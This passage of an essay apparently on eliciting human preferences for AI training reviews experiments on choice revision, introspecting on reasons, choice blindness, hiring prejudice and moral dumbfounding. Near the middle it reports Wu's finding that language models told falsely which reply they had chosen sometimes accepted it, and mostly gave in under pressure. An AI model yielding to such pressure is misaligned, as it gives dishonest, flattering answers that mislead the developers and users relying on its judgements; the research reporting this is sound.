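The experiments disagree partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted a principle and then broken it. Someone who rejected the principle from the beginning, and so had the clearest claim to be breaking it on purpose, never appeared in the results. Herweg and colleagues let everyone revise, and then checked what happened to their own results when they left out the people who had initially declined each principle:

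| Principle | Violations classed as intentional, everyone | Violations classed as intentional, only people who first accepted the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a gamble that is plainly worse | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Same choice when the chances and prizes are the same | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

(The percentages exclude violations that Herweg and colleagues could not clearly classify.) Leaving these people out lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every principle. For transitivity and the principle about equal chances and prizes, the share falls from a clear majority to about half.

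This doesn't explain everything. Branch independence requires that when two gambles share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another in both gambles must not change the choice. The Allais problem tests a very similar principle. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 82% of people accepted branch independence. In the 22 cases where their choices conflicted with it, people changed their choices to fit the principle 55% of the time and never simply dropped it. In Bonn, only 40% accepted it, and even among them intentional violations outnumbered mistakes, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

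One possible reason is that Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed the standard principles with their opposites and with meaningless rules, while Herweg and colleagues showed people only the standard principles. Almost any sensible rule looks attractive next to a rule to reverse your preferences for no reason.

Herweg and colleagues also changed the wording. Nielsen and Rehbeck called each principle a rule and told people that their choices were inconsistent with it, which may suggest that the choices are at fault. Herweg and colleagues called each principle a "choice assistant" and showed only what it would have picked. They also let people review all their choices under one principle together, instead of one conflict at a time. Several conflicts in a row look more like a reason to doubt the principle than a single conflict does, since one can look like a slip. Because Herweg and colleagues made these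 changes together, nobody knows how much each contributed.

The Bonn experiment also tested the effect of how the gambles were displayed. In one problem, the better gamble offered a 20% chance of €30, a 42% chance of €9 and otherwise nothing. The worse gamble had the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. Most people saw the outcomes lined up by the number the computer might draw, so they could see that for some numbers the better gamble would pay nothing while the worse one paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting such a draw has a reason to take the worse gamble. With this display, 52% of people broke the principle against choosing a plainly worse gamble at least once. In an extra group of 112 people who saw only a list of prizes and chances, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, nobody did. For the other three principles, however, between 71% and 87% of the clearly classifiable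 violations in the extra group were still intentional. The display therefore affected how often people broke one of the principles, but it doesn't explain why the two research teams disagree.

The last difference is that one approach presents an abstract principle and the other presents an argument about a specific choice. Coloured circles show a rule's logic but no situation in which someone might want an exception, whereas the Osnabrück participants read Savage's and Allais's arguments about two gambles on the screen. People readily agree that one should keep one's promises, but less readily when keeping one would mean not driving an injured stranger to hospital. An abstract question may therefore overstate people's support for a principle, while in a concrete question a vivid detail may outweigh the principle. No one has yet compared the two approaches with everything else held constant.

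Reasoning-targeted questions therefore have format biases of their own. In these experiments, the shift that an argument causes (s in the previous section) depended on which argument people heard, and probably also on what they saw beside it and what the researchers called it. A researcher who adds an argument to remove the bias of a direct question has to choose all three, and each choice can introduce a new bias.

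### Were people trying to please the experimenter?

Asking people to choose twice makes demand effects more likely, because they may suspect that something was wrong with their first answer. The researchers checked for these effects, but none of their checks rules them out.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs, so being asked to reconsider isn't enough to make people change their answers. But for the inconsistent pairs, the screen showed students that they had chosen one way in one question and the other way in another, which they could easily have taken as a hint. The inconsistency that never declined is better evidence that students weren't just trying to look consistent, since they would then have removed that one too.

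The students could also give "I chose how I thought the experimenters wanted me to choose" as their reason, and did so for about 1% of the inconsistencies they revised and 3% of those they kept. People may not notice such an influence, or may not want to admit it, so these low rates are weak evidence that it was rare.

In Osnabrück, 53% of readers switched after reading Savage's argument and 36% after reading Allais's. If people had switched only to obey the experimenter, these shares should have been the same, so obedience can't be the whole explanation. It could still have added, say, 20 points to both figures. In a related experiment, people were as likely to switch when they saw both arguments as when they saw only the one against their own choice. That result is more reassuring, because people who see both sides have a harder time guessing what the experimenter wants.

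As a check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also used opposite rules, presented by the same experimenter in the same format. People seldom accepted these rules, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. The evidence was weaker at the revision stage, where online participants changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as readily as to fit independence itself. Inattention, obedience or confusion could each explain this.

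### From gambles to moral values

Gambles probably make arguments look less useful than they would be for moral questions. Someone judging whether an injury was malpractice may lack medical facts that an argument can supply. In the Allais problem she already has all the facts, so an argument can only change what she pays attention to and how much it matters to her. If arguments help mostly by informing people, these experiments don't measure most of their benefit.

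Gambles are also an easier case because few people have strong feelings about whether tickets 12 to 100 should affect their choice, and nobody's reputation depends on the answer. When the question is about abortion or immigration, people may defend their first answer more stubbornly, or change it to make the experimenter think well of them. How often people revised their choices between lotteries is therefore a poor guide to how often they would revise a moral judgement.

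Moral principles are also less exact than the sure-thing principle. Anyone can use the table at the start of this section to verify that playing safe once and gambling once breaks it. But suppose a woman believes everyone's life matters equally, yet would save her brother before two strangers. She might see a contradiction, or she might say she never meant equal worth to rule out special duties to family. A researcher who tells her that her answers conflict has taken a side in a moral argument before she has had a chance to revise them.

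The design could still be used for moral questions. Like reflective equilibrium, it lets a person give up either the principle or the judgement about the case. Researchers can also add a simple control that most tests of persuasion lack, by giving some people a principle or argument that nearly everyone would reject on reflection. If people move towards it as often as towards the serious one, as the online participants did with the opposite of independence, researchers should not count the movement as a gain in accuracy.

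## Asking people for their own reasons

In the Allais experiments, much of the result depended on which argument the researcher supplied. Asking people for their own reasons removes this influence, but it gives them no new facts. Giving reasons can change their answers only by making them think for longer or by changing how much weight they give to things they already know. In some experiments, the new weights seem to have been worse than the old ones.

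### Jams and courses

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each. Trained tasters had already rated the jams, which ranged from good to poor. Before giving their ratings, half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote why they had chosen their university major.

The students who wrote about their majors agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55. Among those who explained their tastes, the correlation was 0.11, which is close to no relationship. These figures appear in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. With only five jams, a single swap can change the correlation a lot. A student who ranks the jams exactly as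 the experts do has a correlation of 1, but if she swaps only the best and worst jams, it falls to −0.6.

In Wilson and Schooler's other study, 243 students made a decision with real consequences. According to *Thinking Too Much*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the students read detailed information about nine psychology courses they could take. One group only read the information, another wrote down reasons for or against taking each course, and a third rated how much each piece of information made them want to take the course. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses.

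The students who rated every piece of information preferred the highly rated courses less strongly than those who had only read about the courses. Writing reasons did not reliably change these preferences. Both the students who rated the information and those who wrote reasons were less likely than the readers to register for the highly rated courses, though writing reasons had the weaker effect. Wilson and Schooler concluded that writing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike. Someone who considers each fact about a course in turn may give the lecture time nearly as much weight as the quality of the teaching.

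Both studies judge students' answers against expert opinion, which is a doubtful standard for taste because a student can reasonably like a different jam than the experts do. Wilson raised this objection himself two years later and designed another experiment to address it.

### Regretting a poster

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) judged choices by people's own later satisfaction instead of experts' opinion. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which students had liked in an earlier test. The other three were humorous, such as one of a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women described why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the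 women then rated the posters and were unexpectedly allowed to take one home.

Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter phoned the women without knowing which group each had been in, and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. The two groups had rated their chosen posters about equally high just before taking them home, so the difference appeared later.

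If the women's ordinary preferences accurately predicted what they would enjoy, the format of the direct question introduced little bias, so a large shift in either direction would have made their answers less accurate.

### Reasons that are easy to say

Wilson and colleagues think that people often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked, people name the features that are easiest to describe and sound plausible as reasons. A person who likes a Monet may find it hard to explain the painting's general effect but easy to say that a haystack is a boring subject. After saying this, she concludes that she likes the painting less than she thought.

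A small invented example shows how this could lead to regret. Suppose that a woman values a poster for its atmosphere, which is hard to describe, and its subject, which is easy. The Monet scores 9 for atmosphere and 4 for subject, and the cat scores 3 and 8. She normally gives atmosphere a weight of 0.7 and subject 0.3:

Monet = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5

Cat = 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5

If writing reasons reverses the weights, the result changes:

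Monet = 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5

Cat = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

She takes the cat poster home. Over the next few weeks she looks at it without analysing it, and her usual weights return. The poster is then worth 4.5 to her, and she could have had one worth 7.5.

The women's written reasons are consistent with this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), although hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. For the paintings, the numbers were closer (1.59 against 1.20). An assistant judged how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, and these judgements had an average correlation of 0.93 with the woman's own later ratings of the posters.

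Women who gave reasons and still took a painting had an average satisfaction score of −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women who took a painting without giving reasons. This difference fits less well with the idea that regret came from choosing the wrong poster. The women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but the experimenter reached only six of them. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are hard to interpret because the women chose their own posters. Perhaps some of them switched from one painting to the other, or perhaps finding fault with a picture makes even someone who keeps it like it a little less.

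### Doubts about the evidence

Newell and Shanks think that people have concluded too much from the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because the reasons changed their minds, or perhaps because they wanted to look consistent to the experimenter. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on whatever they could still remember. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. With so few students, this result is no more than suggestive, as Newell and Shanks say in the MIT Press Reader.

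The poster experiment guards fairly well against the possibility that participants were trying to look consistent. The women knew they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter threw the sheets away. They posted their ratings through a slot in a covered box and picked their posters alone, from bins of rolled-up copies that showed only the blank side. But the study had only 43 participants, and its main result on choice is that eight women who gave reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one in the control group.

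Newell and Shanks also ask where the first reactions came from. If students who gave no reasons agreed with experts, they may have evaluated the jams in much the same way, only without writing anything down. The jam study would then be evidence against a certain kind of explaining, but it wouldn't show that people decide better without thinking.

Researchers have tested that broader claim much more. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people facts about four imaginary cars, and reported that 60% chose the best car after solving anagrams, compared with 25% after thinking carefully about the choice. Many other researchers could not reproduce the result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had thought about it. The experimenters also decided for themselves which option was best, and in some of these studies they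 gave a car's cupholders as much weight as its fuel economy. When researchers instead asked people how much each feature mattered to them, most people chose the option that scored highest on their own weights, regardless of how they decided.

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, reported that too much thinking makes preferences less consistent, which would add noise to people's answers as well as bias. After the failed replications, it would be sensible to wait for independent confirmation of this finding too. These failures don't directly contradict Wilson's results, because thinking silently about a choice is a different task from writing down reasons, but they do make it less likely that deliberation in general explains those results.

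The idea that people can't identify their own reasons goes back to an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in the 1970s. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said the pair they chose was better made. Nobody mentioned position, and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that it had influenced the shoppers without their knowing.

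In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks offer a simpler explanation from earlier critics. People usually look at the pairs from left to right. Someone who prefers each new pair whenever it seems no worse than the previous one will end up with the pair on the right. She based her decision on quality, so she is telling the truth when she gives quality as her reason. By the same logic, a person who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one wasn't influenced by the day of the week.

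This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. They believed one pair was better than another when all four were identical. A researcher who asked them why would have received a sincere and sensible reason for a preference that came only from how the stockings were laid out.

### Having to justify a choice

Other studies have examined whether explaining a choice protects people from framing, as when the same $40 looks attractive described as a certain gain and unattractive described as a certain loss. Miller and Fagley (1991) and Sieck and Yates (1997) reported that framing had less effect on people who gave a rationale or wrote about the problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) did not find that having to justify a choice reduced the effect. In their studies, people who enjoy thinking hard were as easily swayed as others when they saw only one description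 of a problem, but were more consistent when they saw both.

That pattern makes sense if people take their reasons from the description in front of them. Someone facing "a certain loss of $60" will probably write that she doesn't want to lose $60. Asking her why invites her to defend her preference but doesn't prompt her to describe the money another way, as showing her the other description would.

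Asking for a justification can even strengthen a bias. Suppose the bicycle shop adds a third bike, an older road bike that costs as much as the red one but is heavier and has worse brakes. The new bike has no bearing on how the red bike compares with the blue one, but adding it would tend to draw people towards the red one. This pull towards an option that is plainly better than an added one is called the attraction effect. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others.

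His explanation was that people who are unsure what they prefer pick the option with the best reasons behind it. "It's better than that one in every way" is an excellent reason for choosing the red bike over the older one. It is easy to give and hard to dispute, but it isn't a reason to choose the red bike over the blue one. A buyer might notice this if she only has to please herself, but having to explain her choice to someone else gives her a motive not to. An annotator who knows that a supervisor will read her reasons has the same motive.

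### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People can also give convincing reasons for a choice they never made. In experiments by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these switches at the time. When they didn't notice, they explained confidently and in detail why they preferred the face in front of them. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

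In 2012, Hall and colleagues tested whether people know their own moral views better than their taste in strangers' faces. Their survey reversed some of the participants' answers, so that someone who had agreed with a moral statement now appeared to disagree with it. People did better than with faces, but they still noticed only between a third and a half of the changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

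In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with the kind of comparison that developers use to train AI systems. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them a reply on a new page, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Four of these times, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

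In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this other reply as "specific and accurate".

The 9% figure probably understates how much people noticed. Two language models classified the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply wasn't the one they had selected. Participants who suspected a website fault and carried on, or who only criticised the reply, were counted as not detecting the swap. Some participants described the reply they had originally chosen without mentioning that a different one was on the screen. When those who described the swap in a later questionnaire are included, 40%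 of participants showed some awareness of it.

Many of the preferences may also have been weak. The pairs came from a public dataset already labeled by earlier annotators, and Wu's participants agreed with those labels 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A person who barely preferred one reply has little to remember and little reason to object. The result may therefore apply more to close comparisons than to cases where one reply is clearly better.

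The swaps also don't show that 91% of the original choices, or any other share, were wrong. Each participant had chosen a reply before the swap, and in ordinary annotation nobody switches the replies afterwards. Wu later trained reward models on data in which he had deliberately reversed some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice. That experiment shows what would happen if labels were wrong, but it doesn't measure how many are.

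The more serious problem for reasoning-targeted questions is that a developer can't tell whether a written justification explains the annotator's choice or only describes whatever was on the page. When people didn't notice a swap, the justifications they wrote were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write.

Giving reasons for a swapped choice may also change later preferences. In other experiments that Wu describes, people who were given the face they had not chosen tended to favour it when they chose again, and people whose political answers had been reversed changed how they intended to vote. If so, asking people to defend an answer they selected by accident can lead them to believe it.

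Replacing the annotators with AI systems doesn't reliably remove the problem. Wu had 15 language models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, compare replies, and then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other reply. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33%. Some models seemed to rely on the reasons they had written down. When DeepSeek-R1 gave its first answer without an explanation, its rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but said the other reply was much better, the typical model gave in more than 90% of the time.

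### When a person's own reasons help

Asking people for their own reasons is least likely to mislead when they can put most of what matters into words. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people have only a few plausible reasons to like, and those are probably the real ones. Similarly, an annotator can point to a wrong date in an AI reply and be fairly sure that it is why she marked the reply down. But if the reply is meant to comfort a bereaved person, she may find it harder to explain why one version sounds warm and the other doesn't. If asked for reasons, she might write about length or grammar instead, and then base her choice on those.

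Experience of the options seems to matter as well. Wilson and colleagues asked 35 of the women how many art courses they had taken, and divided them into two groups. Their average ratings, out of 9, were as follows:

| | Paintings | Humorous posters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer art courses, no reasons | 7.39 | 3.63 |
| Fewer art courses, gave reasons | 5.56 | 6.08 |
| More art courses, no reasons | 6.25 | 4.17 |
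| More art courses, gave reasons | 6.50 | 4.97 |

Giving reasons reversed the order of preference among the women with less training and hardly affected those with more. With so few people, the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, and training had no clear effect on which poster they took. Still, an earlier study of political attitudes had found the same pattern. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people hold beliefs that mostly support the same opinion, so whichever ones they mention lead them to the opinion they already held. An uninformed person's beliefs are more mixed, and the few she can put into words may not represent the rest.

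This complicates using reasons to improve answers on unfamiliar topics. Asking people who know little about carbon storage for their own reasons, instead of giving them balanced information, might lead them to give too much weight to a few stray associations.

Giving people more time to analyse their reasons may not reduce the harm. The experiments allowed a few minutes, whereas Benjamin Franklin advised a friend to spend several days listing the arguments for and against a decision before weighing them. But in another study by Wilson, asking people to analyse their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as asking once. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it didn't have this effect, so an annotator who notices that a reply annoys her may be better off recording the annoyance than explaining it.

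People would also be glad to lose some of their first reactions. Wilson and colleagues mention fear of public speaking and racial prejudice as cases where examining one's reasons could help, though people also use reasons to excuse discrimination.

Asking people for reasons before they choose, as in the jam and poster studies, can change the choice, for better or worse. Asking afterwards leaves the choice as a direct answer, but the explanation may have little to do with it. Asking immediately after the choice at least limits how much people forget.

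Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they answer, which would make it harder to invent a justification later. But this resembles what Wilson and Schooler asked of the students who judged every fact about every course, and those students made the worst choices in the study. A more cautious design would record a direct choice, ask for reasons immediately, and then let the annotator change her answer, keeping both versions. If a second group gave reasons before choosing, a developer could see how much giving reasons changed the answers and look most closely at the items where the two groups disagreed.

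## How the form of a question affects prejudice and moral judgement

An employer deciding whether to call back a job applicant is answering a direct preference question about a person. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how prejudice affects the answer. They sent about 5,000 invented résumés in response to 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name, so on average the two groups of applicants differed only in their names.

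Bertrand and Mullainathan report in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American names, and that the gap was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names had to send about 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. At those rates, if 150 people from each group applied, about 15 with White names and 10 with African-American names would hear back. The name would change the result for only about 5 applicants in 150, so no single employer's decision would look suspicious.

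The experiment relies on a partial standard of accuracy, namely that the name shouldn't matter.

Better qualifications did not close the gap in callbacks. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises field experiments, reports that among résumés with White names, the stronger ones received 30% more callbacks than the weaker ones, but among those with Black names the improvement was not statistically significant. Qualifications are reasons to hire someone, and employers seem to have given them more weight when the applicant had a White name, so adding good reasons to a question may not correct prejudice.

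In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate before the employer decides. They expect that an argument against an applicant based on the name, or on what an employer infers from it, might sound obviously racist and lead at least some judges not to discriminate. They also note that this experiment would differ from Bertrand and Mullainathan's, in which the employers didn't know they were being studied. People who do know may hide their prejudice whichever question they are asked, so a fair test would need a second group who also know they are being studied but answer the direct question.

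Someone arguing for the White applicant has no reason to mention the name. She can say that the other applicant has too little experience, which sounds respectable and may be true. The debate then helps only if the employer or the opposing side notices that experience matters less when the White applicant lacks it.

### One candidate at a time, or two together

Employers can also become less prejudiced without hearing any argument. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012), 554 American college students acted as employers. Other students had already done two rounds of either adding rows of two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. The employers learned a candidate's sex and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They could hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and they earned a dollar for each correct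 answer the person they chose had given in the second round.

This gives a clearer standard of accuracy than most hiring studies have. An employer should want the person who will score highest, and sex did not help predict who that would be. Men and women did about equally well on both tasks, and first-round scores predicted second-round scores equally well for both sexes.

Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman side by side, one with each score, and could hire either or draw from the pool. The results for the arithmetic task, which people tend to associate with men, included a complete reversal:

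| Candidate | Chosen when seen alone | Chosen when seen next to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

In the word task, where the stereotype favours women, employers took the scores into account even when they saw only one candidate. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the lower scorer in separate evaluation and about 8% did so in joint evaluation. The number of options explains some of this fall, but not all of it. A person choosing at random would hire a given candidate half the time when the only alternative is the pool, and a third of the time when there are two candidates and the pool, which is still well above 8%.

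Bohnet and colleagues suggest that seeing two candidates may prompt slower, more deliberate thinking, and that it also gives the employer more information, since a woman who has outscored a man is a small piece of evidence against the stereotype. A simpler possibility is that a score of 9 is much easier to evaluate next to a 10 than alone. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these three explanations.

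In a smaller version of the experiment, 110 employers saw one average candidate and learned the second-round score, which determined their pay. In the arithmetic task, 35% hired the man and 41% the woman. The employers in the main experiment had therefore probably used sex to guess a score they didn't know, rather than disliked the idea of women doing arithmetic. Giving employers the relevant fact can remove this kind of bias more reliably than appealing to fairness, provided that the fact exists and they believe it.

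Joint evaluation is still a direct preference question. It made a large difference without asking employers for reasons or giving them an argument. The conditions were favourable, though, because there was a single agreed measure of merit and one candidate in every pair scored higher on it. The experiment didn't test pairs with equal scores, where employers would have had only the stereotype to distinguish the candidates.

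Outside such tasks, comparing options less obviously gives the better answer. Bohnet and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which people judged two possible outcomes of a negotiation. In one, both sides received an equal share of a smaller sum. In the other, both received more, but the other side got the larger share. People who saw the outcomes separately mostly preferred the equal split, and people who saw them together mostly preferred the one that paid them more. An economist may call the first answer a mistake, since it leaves both sides poorer. Someone who cares about equality may think that the comparison led people to overlook it. In another study, people would pay more to protect animal species than to improve human health when they considered the two causes separately, and the reverse when they considered them together. In that study, neither answer can be called a mistake on the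 grounds that it leaves everyone with less money.

### Reasons that follow the preference

Comparing candidates may not reduce prejudice when a decision involves several qualifications, as hiring decisions usually do. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six studies of job and university applications in which the preferred candidate was sometimes from the participants' own group and sometimes not. Participants justified choices based on race or sex by inflating the importance of their preferred candidate's strengths. Norton and his co-authors call this casuistry, and argue that it lets people appear unbiased to themselves and others.

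One of the admissions experiments shows how researchers can detect this. Participants chose between a Black and a White applicant with different strengths, which the researchers assigned at random. According to *The Judgment Bias Task*, participants favoured the Black applicant either way. If grades had determined the group's preference, participants would have favoured the White applicant whenever he had the better grades. An individual participant who cites grades may still be sincere and consistent.

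This experiment treats any influence of race as an error. A supporter of affirmative action would dispute that, since she may think that a university should give Black applicants some preference and that the participants chose correctly. Even if they did, a developer who learned from their stated reasons would get a false account of what they valued, and that account would change whenever the applicants' strengths were swapped.

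How much people discriminate can depend on when they choose their criteria. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen reported three studies in which participants judged men and women applying for jobs that people associate with one sex. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than claiming that the men and women had different strengths. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

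Suppose that a manager is filling a post for which education and experience both matter. One applicant scores 90 for education and 60 for experience, and the other scores 60 and 90. Before seeing the names, the manager gives education a weight of 0.6 and experience 0.4:

Educated applicant = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

Experienced applicant = 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72

Under fixed weights, the educated applicant gets the job, whether that is the man or the woman. If the manager sets the weights after seeing the names, he can give a weight of 0.6 to whichever qualification the man has. The man then scores 78 every time, and each decision has a sensible justification. If chance decides who has the education, then over many vacancies men would get half of the jobs under the fixed weights and all of them under the flexible ones.

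Asking for reasons before the choice is not enough to get this benefit. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found that such justifications arose naturally while people were evaluating the candidates, not only afterwards as strategic excuses. A manager who has seen both names can lean towards one candidate, find reasons that fit, and only then announce his choice. To constrain his prejudice, he has to fix the criteria before he knows which candidate they will help.

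Fixing the criteria doesn't stop the manager from marking one applicant's interview more generously, or from choosing a criterion such as unbroken employment, which tends to favour men because more women take time off to raise children. Criteria can also be a poor summary of what matters. In Wilson and Schooler's study of psychology courses, students who rated every piece of information made worse choices than those who had only read it. The two findings are compatible because employers can usually say in advance what a job requires, and prejudice can lead them to change their minds later. A student choosing a course, or a picture for her wall, may not be able to list what she will enjoy, and prejudice may not affect her choice.

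Prejudice also may not always run in the same direction. A well-known 2012 experiment found that science faculty were biased against women applying for a laboratory manager job. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* repeated it as a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the methods before the researchers had the results. All three new experiments found a bias against men, according to *REVERSAL*, a blog post by one of the researchers. The change could reflect different attitudes, different samples or a mistake in the original experiment.

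Participants may also behave differently in an experiment than they would at work. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues set out four accounts of how people choose between men and women in such studies. People may discriminate and find excuses for it, or they may see what they expect to see. They may favour women because of liberal ideals, or they may have guessed what the study is about. An argument that warns evaluators about prejudice against women could improve the answers of people who hold it and worsen the answers of people who already favour women. Researchers who fix the criteria in advance don't need to know which kind of person is answering.

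### Moral verdicts and missing reasons

People may also reach moral verdicts first and find reasons for them afterwards. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia about several offensive but apparently harmless actions. In the most famous story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to sleep together once while travelling. They use contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, and some admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

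He took it as evidence that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuition, and that people mostly use reasoning to defend them to others. If that is right, people asked for reasons will often defend their direct answer. This is consistent with the choice-blindness survey in which people argued for moral positions opposite to the ones they had just stated.

Critics have questioned whether the students had no reasons. The philosophers Daniel Jacobson and Peter Railton point out that an action can be wrong because it was dangerous, even if it turned out well. Two people who survive a game of Russian roulette have still done something foolish, and the fact that nobody died doesn't answer that objection. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow. After excluding those people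 and others who appealed to a moral rule, the researchers had hardly anyone left who was truly dumbfounded.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in 2020 that it is too easy to credit people with reasons in this way. Someone may tick "it could cause harm" on a list but not have thought of it unprompted, and may not apply the same principle to other risky activities. Both sides could be partly right. Either way, an interviewer who rebuts each reason may silence a person without showing that the person was wrong. The person may be unable to put their reason into words, or may be answering a more realistic question than the one in the story.

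Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) used Julie and Mark's story for a more direct test in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because children of close relatives are more likely to have birth defects, so it is a poor guide when contraception prevents a pregnancy. Some participants could judge the siblings at once, while others had to wait two minutes. Among those who waited, the strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but the quality of the argument made no clear difference among those who could answer immediately.

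The result is encouraging because a wish to please the researchers doesn't explain it. Both arguments revealed which answer the researchers were defending, so compliant people would have had as much reason to change their judgement after the weak argument as after the strong one. The result also suggests that an annotator who answers within seconds may be influenced by the presence of an argument without weighing it. But this was a single experiment with one unusual story, and interpreting it this way means assuming that good judges respond to good arguments. Both arguments also defended the siblings. A strong argument about the risks they took might have led people to condemn them, so the experiment can't show that acceptance was the more accurate verdict.

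Arguments have less effect when people have already taken a side. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose one of two options in a moral dilemma and then evaluate reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and in every condition most people kept their first answer. Participants also rated reasons for their own side as better. A developer who records a direct answer before showing an argument can measure the argument's effect, but may also reduce it, because the person has already committed to an answer.

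### Philosophers and the order of cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether professional philosophers, who are practised in moral reasoning, are less influenced by the form of a question than other people. In the study, 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside universities judged pairs of moral cases in different orders. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. People who have just considered pushing the man tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first.

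This experiment needs only a weak standard of accuracy. Philosophers disagree about whether either action is right, but hardly anyone thinks the answer depends on which case a person reads first. By this standard, the philosophers did no better than the other two groups, since the order affected all three by similar amounts.

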